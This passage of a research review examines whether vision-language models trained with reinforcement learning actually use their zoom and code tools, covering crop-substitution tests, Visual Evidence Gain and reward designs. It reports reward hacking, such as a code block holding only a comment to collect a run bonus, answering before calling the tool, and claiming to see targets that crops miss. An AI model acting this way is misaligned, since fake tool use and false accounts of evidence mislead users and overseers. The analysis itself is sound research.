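Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models, by contrast, often detected that a crop didn't match their request and tried again, but received another random crop. For example, when asked what a glove was made of and given a random crop, Mini-o3 wrote that it had missed the glove and chose another region. Given a blank image for the same question, Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned a technical problem and answered "rubber" from the full picture. DeepEyes suggested rubber before zooming in, received random noise, and wrote that the glove did indeed look like rubber.

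Retries, though sensible, used up the limit of 12 calls in 84.8% of Mini-o3's rollouts, 59.2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 50.3% of Qwen3-VL-4B's. A rollout that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at that point, accuracy rose to 36.6% for Mini-o3, 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

Even these scores are well below the 82% to 84% that the same models reach without the tool. The random crops must therefore have misled or disrupted the models as well as depriving them of useful evidence. The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the models respond to their crops, but a poor measure of how much real crops help. On V\*, the tool raised the models' accuracy by only 4.4 to 6.9 points.

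### Visual Evidence Gain

The step-level test avoids these chain reactions by measuring the effect of one crop immediately. Wang and colleagues stop the model before a zoom, insert the marker that opens its answer, and read the probability it gives to each option. They then compute a gap:

g = P(right option) − P(most likely wrong option)

They repeat the reading after the real crop and after a random crop, with the same request in both cases. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two changes:

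VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

Suppose that, before zooming in, a model assigns the right option a probability of 0.50 and the best wrong option 0.30, a gap of 0.20. After the real crop, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, a gap of 0.75. After a random crop, they are 0.60 and 0.25, a gap of 0.35. The real crop raised the gap by 0.55 and the random crop raised it by 0.15, so VEG is the difference, 0.40. The starting gap cancels out of the formula, but it is needed to calculate how much of the improvement any crop would have produced.

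The table shows the averages on V\*. The last column covers only calls made when the gap was 0.95 or less, so the crop could still help.

| Model | Change after the real crop | Change after a random crop | VEG | VEG when not already confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 0.55 |

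For DeepEyes, a random crop produced 87% of the real crop's improvement. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the direct path from T to Y. Alternatively, the reading before the zoom may understate DeepEyes's confidence. Its bonus required a zoom, so the model probably had little practice at answering before one. The gap was above 0.95 before only 37% of its calls, although in the crop test the model had usually stated its answer by then.

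A small minority of DeepEyes's zooms do seem to matter, so Wang and colleagues go slightly too far in calling them structurally inactive. VEG was within 0.01 of zero for 81% of the zooms, but when DeepEyes wasn't already confident, its average VEG was slightly higher than Mini-o3's.

VEG measures the model's immediate preference, not the answer it would eventually write. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, so outside researchers can't compute it for closed models such as OpenAI's o3.

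### Four groups of rollouts

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort the rollouts of four models into groups. "No call" rollouts contain no tool calls. In "Calling Without Looking", either the gap was already above 0.95 before the first call, or every crop had a VEG below 0.01. In "Looking Without Planning", at least one crop helped, but the model kept zooming in after the gap had passed 0.95 or ran out of calls. The remaining rollouts are "Calibrated".

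The last column shows how many points the Calibrated rollouts contributed to the tool's overall effect on accuracy. This contribution can exceed the overall effect because other groups can lower accuracy.

| Model | No call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Calibrated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | +0.5 of 0.0 |
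| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +3.5 of +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +7.6 of +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +3.3 of +5.5 |

DeepEyes's 19.4% share of answers without a call is hard to reconcile with its average of one call per question and with the 100% call rate that *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* reports for V\*. The shares also depend on the cut-offs. Mini-o3's Calibrated share ranges from 33.0% to 52.4% as the confidence threshold varies between 0.80 and 0.99, though the order of the models stays much the same.

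VEG measures movement towards the right answer, so the definition of Calibrated rollouts selects those in which a crop helped. This makes it less surprising that they provide most of the gain.

"Calling Without Looking" is also a misleading name for many of the rollouts it covers. The published counts imply that Qwen3-VL-8B strongly favoured the right answer before its first tool call in about 93% of its rollouts in this group. The figure for DeepEyes is about 40%, and the crop made no difference in most of its other rollouts in the group.

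Qwen3-VL-8B did look at its crops. Only 24% of its rollouts fall into the two groups in which a crop helped, yet 59% ran to the call limit when the crops were random. It must therefore have noticed the wrong crop in many rollouts that would have been labelled "without looking" had the crop been real. Those calls resemble a careful person's second look, which is usually unnecessary but would catch a mistake. DeepEyes shows no such reaction to random crops, so the label fits its calls much better.

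The rule also has a smaller flaw. If a rollout's only crop pushes the model towards a wrong answer, its VEG is negative, and the rule counts the rollout as "without looking" even though the crop had an effect.

### The rewards behind the six models

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning with an outcome reward alone causes these failures. They say that testing this would take matched training runs that differ only in the reward. The models they audited are poorly suited to testing the hypothesis, because most were trained with rewards for more than a correct answer.

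Zheng and colleagues gave DeepEyes a bonus for calling the tool, and Su and colleagues did the same for Pixel Reasoner. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists three rewards for training with visual tools. One is for a correct answer, another is for good reasoning across turns as judged by a larger model, and the third compares the number of calls with an expert's estimate of how many the question needs.

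Two papers describe Mini-o3's training without settling whether it also earned a bonus for its calls. *LogT* (2026) groups it with models that combined a cold start with reinforcement learning strategies designed for the tool. *InSight-o3* (2025) mentions a masking technique for rollouts that exceed the turn limit, which encourages the model to take more turns.

Hou and colleagues say Thyme's reward resembles one of their own variants, which adds a consistency reward to the accuracy reward. *Thyme* (2025) describes a model that uses a question's type and difficulty to decide whether to write code, so the model's low call rate may be partly intentional.

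| Model | Cold start | Training signal besides correct answers | Response to random crops on V\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | No | Format, and a bonus for zooming in when the answer is right | None |
| Pixel Reasoner | Yes | Bonus while visual operations are rare, penalty for too many | Slight |
| Thyme | Yes | Consistency | Slight, with few calls to corrupt |
| Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B | Yes | Quality of reasoning, and number of calls | Strong |
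| Mini-o3 | Yes | Masking that encourages more turns | Strong |

Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding tool calls strengthens the path from T to Y, but a pure outcome reward doesn't reward tool calls. This part of their argument fits the DeepEyes bonus much better, since the model soon stopped zooming in without that bonus.

They also argue that a correct rollout scores the same whether or not the model used its crop, but this applies equally to DeepEyes's reward and to an outcome reward. Hou and colleagues more accurately blame rewards that depend on the final answer or on whether the model called a tool, and not on how it used the tool.

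A bonus for calls can't be the whole explanation either, since the Qwen3-VL models had a reward tied to their number of calls and still responded strongly to what the calls returned. DeepEyes is also the only one of the six without a cold start, so it saw no worked examples of how to read a crop before reinforcement learning began. The models also differ in their training questions, and two of the six started from a newer base model. With so many differences among six models, the lack of worked examples is as plausible a cause of DeepEyes's unused zooms as its reward.

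## How reliance on the tool changes during training

Two studies tested each model repeatedly as it trained, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing finished models. One repeated the training of DeepEyes, whose reward includes a bonus for zooming in. The other followed two models rewarded only for correct answers.

### A replication of DeepEyes training

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* replicated the original recipe with the same 47,000 training questions. Every ten training steps, the researchers tested the model with and without the zoom tool. They also checked whether the model wrote as if the target was visible in the first crop, both when it was visible and when it wasn't.

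| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on V\* without the tool | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy on HR-Bench 4K without the tool | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Claims to see the target when the crop shows it | 75.4% | 100% |
| Claims to see the target when the crop misses it | 51.7% | 100% |

At the start of training, the model claimed to see the target about 24 percentage points more often when the crop contained it than when it did not, which is a weak ability to read a crop. By the end, that ability had disappeared, and the model claimed to see the target in every crop.

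The model kept zooming in, though the tool now did little to improve its accuracy. At the end of training, access to the tool raised its score by 2.2 points on V\* (about four questions) and by 1.0 point on HR-Bench 8K, and lowered it by 2.0 points on HR-Bench 4K.

The researchers suspect that the training questions are the cause. If the model can answer a question from the full image, it earns the reward whatever the crop shows, so nothing in training requires it to read the crop. As the model's vision improves, it can answer more questions this way, and selection fades as the two-kind formula predicts. The researchers then built a training method that picks questions on which a correct crop still helps.

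Zheng and colleagues filtered the DeepEyes questions before training, removing those that the base model always or never got right. Among the questions about fine visual detail, they kept only those that the model could solve when given the correct region of the image. But a question that is solvable with the right crop may also be solvable without it, and a filter applied once doesn't account for the model's improvement during training.

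The hypothesis explains why training didn't protect the model's ability to read crops, but not why false claims rose to 100%. If the model's remarks about a crop don't affect its answer, rewarding correct answers doesn't favour any particular remark, so something else must have favoured the claim.

The claim may usually have been true. Zheng and colleagues found that DeepEyes aimed its crops better as training went on, and if most of a model's crops show the target, it can report seeing the target every time and usually be right. The bonus may also have contributed, because it requires only one zoom. A rollout that zooms once, reports seeing the target and answers correctly gets the full reward. Reporting a miss and zooming again adds no reward and gives the model more chances to go wrong. The replication used only one reward and one set of questions, so it can't separate these explanations.

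### Measuring what the tool adds

The second study avoids the complication of the bonus by using a pure outcome reward. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to use a crop-and-zoom tool. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with such a tool. Both models were trained on about 15,000 questions, roughly 80% of them from collections of high-resolution images meant to encourage zooming.

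Training lasted 1,600 updates. The researchers tested each model at the start and after every 80 updates, which makes 21 checkpoints. They used six benchmarks: V\*, the two HR-Bench sets, and the easy, medium and hard parts of VisualProbe, another test of visual search. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question once with the tool available and once without it.

Their framework, Measure-Explain-Diagnose, starts from the gap between the two scores at update t:

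G(t) = accuracy with tool(t) − accuracy without tool(t)

Any change in accuracy with the tool is then the sum of two parts:

change in accuracy with tool = change in accuracy without tool + change in G

The first part is the model's improvement without the tool. The second is the change in how much access to the tool helps or hurts. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, with arrows from the start of training to the end.

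| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% → 63.4% | 41.9% → 65.4% | −6.4 → +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% → 69.3% | 61.2% → 74.2% | +8.2 → +4.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL improved by 23.4 points with the tool and by about 15.0 without it, so the tool's effect on its score rose by 8.4 points during training. Qwen3-VL improved by 13.0 points with the tool and by 16.3 without it. The tool therefore became less useful to Qwen3-VL during training, though it still helped at the end.

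Ma and colleagues summarise each run with a tool contribution ratio. They add up the absolute size of each part over the whole of training, giving B_free for the tool-free part and B_tool for the tool-induced part, and calculate

S = B_tool / (B_free + B_tool)

The ratio was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, and the paper concludes that over 70% of the learning shows up without the tool. That conclusion is reasonable, but the ratio is easy to misread. It uses absolute sizes, so a decline in the tool's benefit also counts as a contribution from the tool. Qwen3-VL's 0.22 mostly reflects such a decline. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.20 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.10 to 0.31 for Qwen3-VL.

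Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.4% without the zoom tool's description in its prompt and 42.2% with the description and a working tool. When the prompt included the description but the tool was blocked, it scored 42.6%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the description rather than from zooming, and some of the model's later "tool learning" consisted of getting used to the description.

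Blocking the tool lowered Qwen3-VL's score even more, to 40.0%, compared with 53.0% when the prompt didn't mention a tool. Results "without tools" can therefore differ greatly depending on whether researchers remove the tool from the prompt or only forbid it.

### Whether the tool taught the model to manage without it

Nearly all of the improvement in tool-free accuracy seems to come from ordinary practice at answering the questions. Ma and colleagues ran the same training without the tool to test whether practice with crops had taught the models to see fine details in the full image. Across the 21 checkpoints, models trained without the tool differed from the tool-trained models by less than two points in tool-free accuracy on average.

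This makes it unlikely that early zooming serves as scaffolding, the explanation Kim and colleagues proposed for the small advantage their model kept after it stopped zooming. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) examines the same idea in a model that received a cold start before GRPO. Its gap between accuracy with and without tools peaked at 6.4 points at step 125 and then fell to 3.6, while the overall score kept rising.

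A shrinking gap between accuracy with and without tools shows that tool-free accuracy is catching up, but not that the model has learned to do what the tool did. *Tool-to-Self* proposes a stricter measure. It takes questions that a model gets wrong alone but right with a tool. It then counts those that the tool-trained model now solves without tools but a model trained on the same data without tools still gets wrong. Similar averages, like those in Ma and colleagues' comparison, could hide a few such questions if results on other questions went the opposite way.

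### Four kinds of gain and harm

The gap G can stay near zero because the tool does nothing, or because it fixes as many answers as it spoils. To tell these apart, Ma and colleagues divide the questions at each checkpoint into F, those the model fails without the tool, and S, those it gets right without it. They then look at what happens when the tool is available, with c for a question on which the model calls the tool and n for one on which it doesn't:

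G = P(F) · P(c | F) · P(right | c, F)
 + P(F) · P(n | F) · P(right | n, F)
 − P(S) · P(c | S) · P(wrong | c, S)
 − P(S) · P(n | S) · P(wrong | n, S)

The first line, call gain, covers failures that become right answers when the model calls the tool. The second, schema gain, covers failures that become right answers without a call, where the schema is the tool's description in the prompt. The third, call harm, covers right answers lost when the model calls the tool, and the fourth, schema harm, covers those lost without a call.

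Each line multiplies three quantities: how many questions are in the group, how often the model makes that choice, and how often the choice leads to that result. The following example applies the formula to 1,000 questions. All its numbers are invented.

| Term | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Call gain | 500 × 60% × 20% = 60 | 350 × 60% × 20% = 42 |
| Schema gain | 500 × 40% × 10% = 20 | 350 × 40% × 5% = 7 |
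| Call harm | 500 × 50% × 40% = 100 | 650 × 50% × 4% = 13 |
| Schema harm | 500 × 50% × 10% = 25 | 650 × 50% × 4% = 13 |
| Gap | 60 + 20 − 100 − 25 = −45 | 42 + 7 − 13 − 13 = +23 |

During training, this model goes from 500 right answers to 650 without the tool, and from 455 to 673 with it. The gap moves from −4.5 points to +2.3 entirely because the tool turns fewer right answers into wrong ones. Its calls correct fewer wrong answers than before, and a call on a question the model gets wrong without the tool is no more likely to succeed. A developer looking only at the scores might wrongly think that the model had learned to use its tool.

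### Less harm, but little more help

The real models followed much the same pattern. The table shows the two success and failure rates that matter most for calls.

| Model | Calls that fixed an answer the model got wrong without the tool | Calls that spoiled an answer it got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.7% → 13.2% | 39.8% → 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.1% → 36.6% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

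Spoiled answers fell sharply for both models. The changes in fixed answers are small enough to be chance, since the confidence intervals at the start and end of training overlap. Qwen2.5-VL mainly reduced its schema harm, and Qwen3-VL its call harm. Qwen2.5-VL's call gain rose early and then levelled off, while Qwen3-VL's declined throughout. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to limit the harm from the tool but did not master its use.

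The share of wrong answers that the tool fixes stays flat, but this may understate what the models learned, because the questions they still fail without the tool get harder during training. The researchers therefore tracked the questions each model had failed at the start, and the success rate of tool calls on these rose substantially. But by then the models could answer some of these questions without the tool, and when the researchers excluded those, little improvement remained. The first measure overstates the tool's benefit and the second understates it, so the true figure probably lies in between.

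The terms "gain" and "harm" may also suggest more causation than the formula can show. A model sometimes changes its answer just because its prompt has changed, and every such change counts as a gain or a harm. If training makes a model's answers more stable, gain and harm will both shrink even if the tool has no influence.

Some of the gains look real, however. The two models had 269 call gains between them at the end of training. Two PhD students and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the crop had helped, and they agreed that it had in 93.0% of Qwen3-VL's cases and 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's. This is considerably better than DeepEyes's record of answering before its crop arrives, although a plausible crop doesn't prove that the answer depended on it.

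### The questions that stayed unsolved

Ma and colleagues also looked at what went wrong on questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training. On three of the benchmarks, the trained model also failed 370 of these questions when it had the tool. It never called the tool on 271 of them and called it at least once on the other 99. Two of the researchers labelled all 99 failures with a call and a random 100 of those without one.

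| What happened | Number labelled |
|---|---|
| No call, though the model should have made one | 82 |
| No call, and not clearly a missed opportunity | 18 |
| Wrong crop | 52 |
| Right crop with enough evidence, but a wrong answer | 37 |
| Right crop, but the target was still hard to make out | 10 |

If the sample of 100 is typical, missed calls account for about 220 of the 370 failures, or 60%, and wrong crops account for 14%. The model could have ignored its tool's output only in the 10% of failures, about 37, where the crop was good but the answer was wrong. In some of those, the model may have misread the crop instead. Skipping the tool is therefore a much bigger problem for this model than ignoring its output. But the review covers only wrong answers, so it would miss any tool calls that had no effect on a correct answer.

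An outcome reward does little to correct these missed calls, because a group of rollouts provides no training signal when every rollout skips the tool and fails.

### The same questions with a different reward

Ma and colleagues also compared rewards on a small scale, using the same models and questions. Besides the version with no tool, they trained one that received an extra 0.1 when it called the tool and answered correctly, much like the DeepEyes bonus.

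With the bonus, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool much more often, both on questions that needed it and on questions that didn't. Call gain and call harm both rose, while the chance that a call would fix a wrong answer improved only modestly. The three versions of Qwen3-VL behaved much alike. The model's earlier exposure to the tool apparently mattered more than this change in the reward.

Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison, starting from Mini-o3 and using questions about 3D scenes. Their model almost stopped zooming when rewarded only for correct answers, as described earlier, and did so again on a larger set of 6,000 questions. With a bonus modelled on DeepEyes, it zoomed constantly but was only marginally more accurate.

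These comparisons show that a bonus can control how often a model calls its tool. They measure calls and accuracy, but not whether the answer would change if the crop did, so they don't show how the bonus affects faithfulness. The DeepEyes replication tested how the model responded to crops without the target, but under only one reward. Neither of the two studies that followed models through training replaced crops throughout matched runs that differed only in their reward, so we can't tell whether the reward for correct answers, the bonus or the questions caused the collapse in DeepEyes's ability to read its crops.

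### How far this carries over to code

Some models that write code for visual tasks show a similar pattern. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, examined Thyme and DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that also writes Python. In one example, a model asked what a glove was made of wrote code that reloaded the original image and displayed it unchanged.

Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93% were also solvable without them. For Thyme, the figure was 96%. These counts are generous because they include a problem if either the same model with tools forbidden or a separate model trained without tool calls solved it.

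Tool calls corrected answers about as often as they spoiled them in both DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. On questions where DeepEyesV2 made a call, the tool turned a wrong answer into a right one 9.3% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.4% of the time. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

Guo and colleagues also kept DeepEyesV2's code but replaced the results with an empty placeholder. Its accuracy on V\* rose from 82.2% to 83.8%. Its average accuracy on six tests of visual mathematics fell by only about 1.5 points, though it fell by 4.2 on one of them, MathVerse. When they instead kept the results and removed the code, the average fell by about 6 points. The model seems to have relied more on writing the code than on the results.

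In all of these tasks, the model receives the image directly. A crop adds information only when the model received the full image at a reduced resolution. *Tool-to-Self* tests whether the crop adds information by running the tool on the reduced version. If that crop is enough to answer the question, the model already had the evidence and could in principle learn to answer without the tool.

A Python program can return information that isn't in the model's input in any form and that the model can't work out itself. When Koplow and colleagues removed code execution from the logical-rule task described earlier, accuracy fell to around chance. More practice at reading the question is unlikely to restore that accuracy.

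Calls to code tools can also increase with training. They did in Xu and Wang's number puzzles and in the mathematics models of Zeng and colleagues, who found that the trained models made more calls than the questions required, even by a generous estimate.

The Measure-Explain-Diagnose framework could help show whether the extra calls improve accuracy, since it needs only a log of the calls and scores with and without the tool. Ma and colleagues applied it only to cropping. For models that write Python, it would probably show that accuracy without the tool catches up on short sums, which a model can learn to do itself, but stays lower on long calculations.

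## Rewards for tool calls and for the evidence they return

A reward for correct answers gives no credit for the tool call itself, so many projects add a process reward for it. The simplest process rewards give credit for any call, or for any program that runs. More careful ones depend on what the call returned. Models usually learn to do what the added reward measures, which is often less than its designers intended.

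### Paying for code that runs

The software that runs a model's code already records whether the code crashed, so rewarding successful runs takes almost no extra work. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images by writing Python. They tried a DeepEyes-style bonus that rewarded successful runs when the answer was correct.

One rollout earned this bonus without computing anything. The model correctly answered "5" and added a code block containing only a comment that the task needed no code because the answer was visible in the image. Python skips comments, so the block ran without an error and the software recorded a tool success rate of 100%. The rollout scored 1.8 in total, above the 1.0 for its correct answer. Song and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

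Their own reward pays more for tool use on questions the model finds hard:

bonus = (½ + ½ · c) · d · (successful runs / all runs)

d = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(0.5 − μ))) − 0.2

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and μ is the share of the group's rollouts that are correct. If one rollout in eight is correct, d is about 0.62. If seven in eight are correct, d is about −0.02, so running code slightly lowers the score. When the researchers removed the 0.2, the model made steadily more calls with little gain in accuracy.

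They also subtract 0.5 whenever a program fails. The full penalty applies to the turn that contained the program, and each earlier turn receives a fifth of the amount applied to the turn after it. Later turns don't receive it, which avoids some of the shared credit that GRPO normally produces.

Under this reward, the comment trick gains a model almost nothing on easy questions. But the formula still counts a program that contains only a comment as a successful run. On a question that one rollout in eight answers correctly, such a program would receive 0.62 with a right answer and 0.31 with a wrong one.

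The table shows averages over seven benchmarks for three rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy | Turns per question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and format | 66.8% | 1.42 |
| The same, plus the DeepEyes bonus | 65.6% | 2.26 |
| The same, plus the adaptive bonus and failure penalty | 68.1% | 1.35 |

The DeepEyes bonus made rollouts much longer without making them more accurate. Song and colleagues say that rewarding only correct answers discouraged tool use, but their own model took slightly fewer turns than the model trained with that reward. More frequent tool use therefore does not easily explain their model's higher accuracy.

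### Answering first and calling afterwards

A bonus for calling a tool and answering correctly is the same whether the model makes the call before or after it answers. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes what a model can do when the order doesn't affect its reward. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B tools for zooming, rotating, flipping and drawing on images, then compared several rewards on the same questions.

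When rewarded only for correct answers and good formatting, the model often skipped the tools and guessed from the original image. Sometimes it zoomed in once without changing its answer. Adding the DeepEyes bonus made it call tools more often, but it frequently gave an answer before using them. These observations come from case studies, and the paper doesn't count how often either behaviour occurred. It also gives conflicting descriptions of the model trained without the bonus, which it describes as almost never calling tools but also as staying near one call per question.

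The bonus raised the score on rotated and flipped documents from 62.6% to 71.1%, but lowered accuracy on V\* questions about more than one object from 89.5% to 80.3%.

The project's own method, ToolsRL, teaches tool use first and question answering second. For the first 200 steps, the reward compares the model's tool calls with annotations. A zoom is scored by

2·TP / (2·TP + 0.1·FP + FN)

TP is the area of the target inside the crop, FP is the area of the crop outside the target, and FN is the area of the target outside the crop. If a 1,000-pixel crop contains all of a 100-pixel target, the score is 200/(200 + 90), or about 0.69. If FP and FN had equal weights, it would be 0.18. The score penalizes a wide crop lightly because the model can still see the target in it.

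In the rotation exercises, the model had to identify which image was upright. Even with exact annotations, it learned to choose the original image without rotating anything when the training set included documents that were already upright. Removing those documents raised the later score on rotated and flipped documents from 67.1% to 79.4% and reduced tool calls from about seven per question to four.

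The model's tool use also depended on which calls the reward covered. When only the best call in a rollout counted, the model made many redundant calls, since extra attempts did not lower the reward. When only the call that produced the image named in the answer counted, the model made few calls and explored less. ToolsRL averages the two scores.

For the next 200 steps, the reward covered only correct answers and format. The model kept making about three to five calls per question, and its score on rotated and flipped documents reached 77.3%. Training with the tool and answer rewards together from the start gave 58.1%. An outcome reward can therefore sustain tool use in a model that already uses its tools well, at least when the tools help. Turning a sideways page upright does help, but the researchers didn't alter any tool outputs to check whether the answers depended on them.

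### Tool-Aware Policy Optimization

Most images have no annotations showing where to zoom, so Hou and colleagues use a second model as a judge in Tool-Aware Policy Optimization, the method they used to train CodeV. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it on 333,000 examples of answering questions with code before applying this method.

During reinforcement learning, the model produces eight rollouts per question. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the question and the images that the model's code returned. It doesn't receive the code or the model's reasoning because the researchers found judging them resource-intensive and unreliable. They instruct the judge to give a score of 1 if the images clearly show at least one object mentioned in the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match.

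The tool score r_tool is the average over the rollout's code calls. The full reward is

R = λ_acc · r_acc + λ_tool · r_tool

where r_acc is the score for the answer and λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc, so that correctness matters more. The training algorithm is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. For tasks that don't involve finding something in an image, the tool score is normally close to zero. Obvious misuse, such as invalid coordinates or repeated crops that change nothing, earns a negative score.

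The next table gives a worked example for a group of four rollouts, with invented weights of 1 for the answer and 0.5 for the tool. A rollout without a tool call is assumed to have a tool score of zero.

| Answer | Crop | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Shows the target | 1.5 | +0.47 |
| Right | Misses the target | 1.125 | +0.09 |
| Right | No call | 1.0 | −0.03 |
| Wrong | Shows the target | 0.5 | −0.53 |

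A crop that misses the target still earns more than no crop, because the lowest score in the judge's instructions is 0.25. Part of this reward is therefore a bonus for calling the tool. Training also makes the good crop in the last row less likely, because it gets the same negative advantage as the wrong answer in its rollout. Hou and colleagues describe their tool rewards as step-wise, but they add them into a single total for the rollout, so all its steps still share the same credit.

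The trained model's crops were relevant considerably more often than those of earlier models. The percentages here are out of all test questions, and a question counts as "right with a relevant crop" only if the answer is correct and the crop is relevant.

| Model | V\*, right | V\*, right with a relevant crop | HR-Bench 8K, right | HR-Bench 8K, right with a relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
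| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

CodeV did best on both benchmarks, but on the larger images fewer than a fifth of its correct answers came with a relevant crop. The improvement mainly shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for, because the test closely resembles the reward. In both, a judge decides whether an image shows something mentioned in the question, although GPT-4o did the judging in the test.

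Hou and colleagues also trained the same cold-started model with other rewards. When rewarded for accuracy alone, it drifted towards answering in text without tools. This is fairly good evidence that the outcome reward caused the skipping, since the same starting model didn't do this under the full method. With the accuracy reward, average accuracy was 51.2% on reasoning benchmarks and 67.5% on perception benchmarks, compared with 54.2% and 69.7% with the full method. Using GPT-5-nano as the judge gave 52.4% and 68.7%, so the choice of judge mattered. Hou and colleagues don't report how relevant the crops were under the other rewards, so it is hard to separate the effect of the tool reward from that of the cold start.

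CodeV also responded much more than DeepEyes when the researchers replaced its crops with random ones. Its written reasoning changed on 82.7% of V\* questions, its later tool calls on 44.5% and its final answer on 8.9%. The figures for DeepEyes were 5.2%, 0.5% and 5.2%. When CodeV received a bad crop, it often switched to reasoning without the tool or answered directly, which helps explain why its answer usually stayed the same.

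### Good crops that the model rejects

A later paper, *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, reports that CodeV reads its crops badly. In the crop test described earlier, CodeV answered that the target was not visible for 87.9% of crops that contained it and 99.3% of crops that did not. Its answer therefore depended only slightly on whether the target was there.

The problem also occurred when CodeV, rather than the researchers, chose the crop. When its first crop contained the target, CodeV still answered that the target wasn't visible in 84.1% of cases. The published error rates imply that about 79% of CodeV's first crops contained the target, compared with about 72% for DeepEyes and 52% for Pixel Reasoner. Tool-Aware Policy Optimization thus seems to have made the model better at choosing where to crop without teaching it to recognise the target in the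 result.

CodeV's reward does not penalize the model for falsely denying that a crop shows the target, because the judge never receives the model's description of the crop. A model that rejects a good crop, makes another good one and then answers correctly gets the same reward as one that uses the first. In one example, CodeV zoomed in on the right area, denied that the target was there, zoomed in again and answered correctly. Access to the tool raised its accuracy by only 3.0 points on V\* and 1.1 points on HR-Bench 8K.

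CodeV's habit may have come from its cold-start training examples. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection of examples, originally built for Thyme. In some examples with two tool calls, it labels the first call unhelpful and the second helpful. Its instructions for explaining these labels cover the case where an "unhelpful" crop does contain the target, so some of the examples probably reject usable crops, and CodeV could have learned to do the same. Nobody appears to have tested this by retraining CodeV without those examples.

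Wang and colleagues also found that CodeV averaged 3.2 calls per question on HR-Bench 4K, which would be consistent with the model often rejecting a crop and trying again. But CodeV's developers report three or more calls on at most 1% of questions, so the two groups must have run the model or counted its calls differently.

### A judge that reports back

After each tool call in FaithEyes, a second copy of the model judges the returned crop, and its verdict affects both the reward and what the main model sees next. The second copy receives the question and the cropped image, but not the reasoning or code that led to it. It decides whether the image helps and gives a short reason. The main model always receives the reason, but it receives the image only if the verdict is positive.

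The tool reward is the share of calls that both run and help:

r_tool = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.2 times the share of tool calls that are helpful. A rollout with one helpful call gains 0.2, and one with a helpful and an unhelpful call gains 0.1. A rollout whose only crop misses the target gains nothing, unlike in Tool-Aware Policy Optimization.

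To see what each part contributed, Wang and colleagues trained versions without the feedback, without the scaling by helpful calls, and without either. The last three columns cover correct rollouts that used crops and give the share with at least one helpful crop. For this comparison, they kept the crops that FaithEyes would have discarded.

| Version | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Helpful crop, V\* | Helpful crop, HR-Bench 4K | Helpful crop, HR-Bench 8K |
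|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4% | 51.3% | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
| No feedback | 77.8% | 49.5% | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% |
| No scaling | 78.1% | 50.2% | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 76.1% | 48.4% | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% |

Without the scaling, the share of helpful crops on the largest images fell from 53.1% to 9.8%, while perception accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of finished models in earlier sections, because the researchers changed one part of the training and measured the crops as well as the answers. However, Qwen3-VL-235B both judged the crops in this test and wrote the explanations in the training examples, so FaithEyes may have learned to produce crops that this particular model rates as helpful.

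The results still don't show how much the answers depend on the crops. On V\*, the judge's text received more than twice as much attention as the helpful crops did, and Wang and colleagues caution that their attention results don't prove the model relies on images. The judge's reason can also contain the answer, for example by mentioning that a shirt is white. That could be a legitimate way to use the tool, since the judge receives only the question and the crop. To test whether the answer depends on the crop in this way, researchers would have to swap the crop before the judge saw it.

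### Why a bonus tied to correct answers can fail

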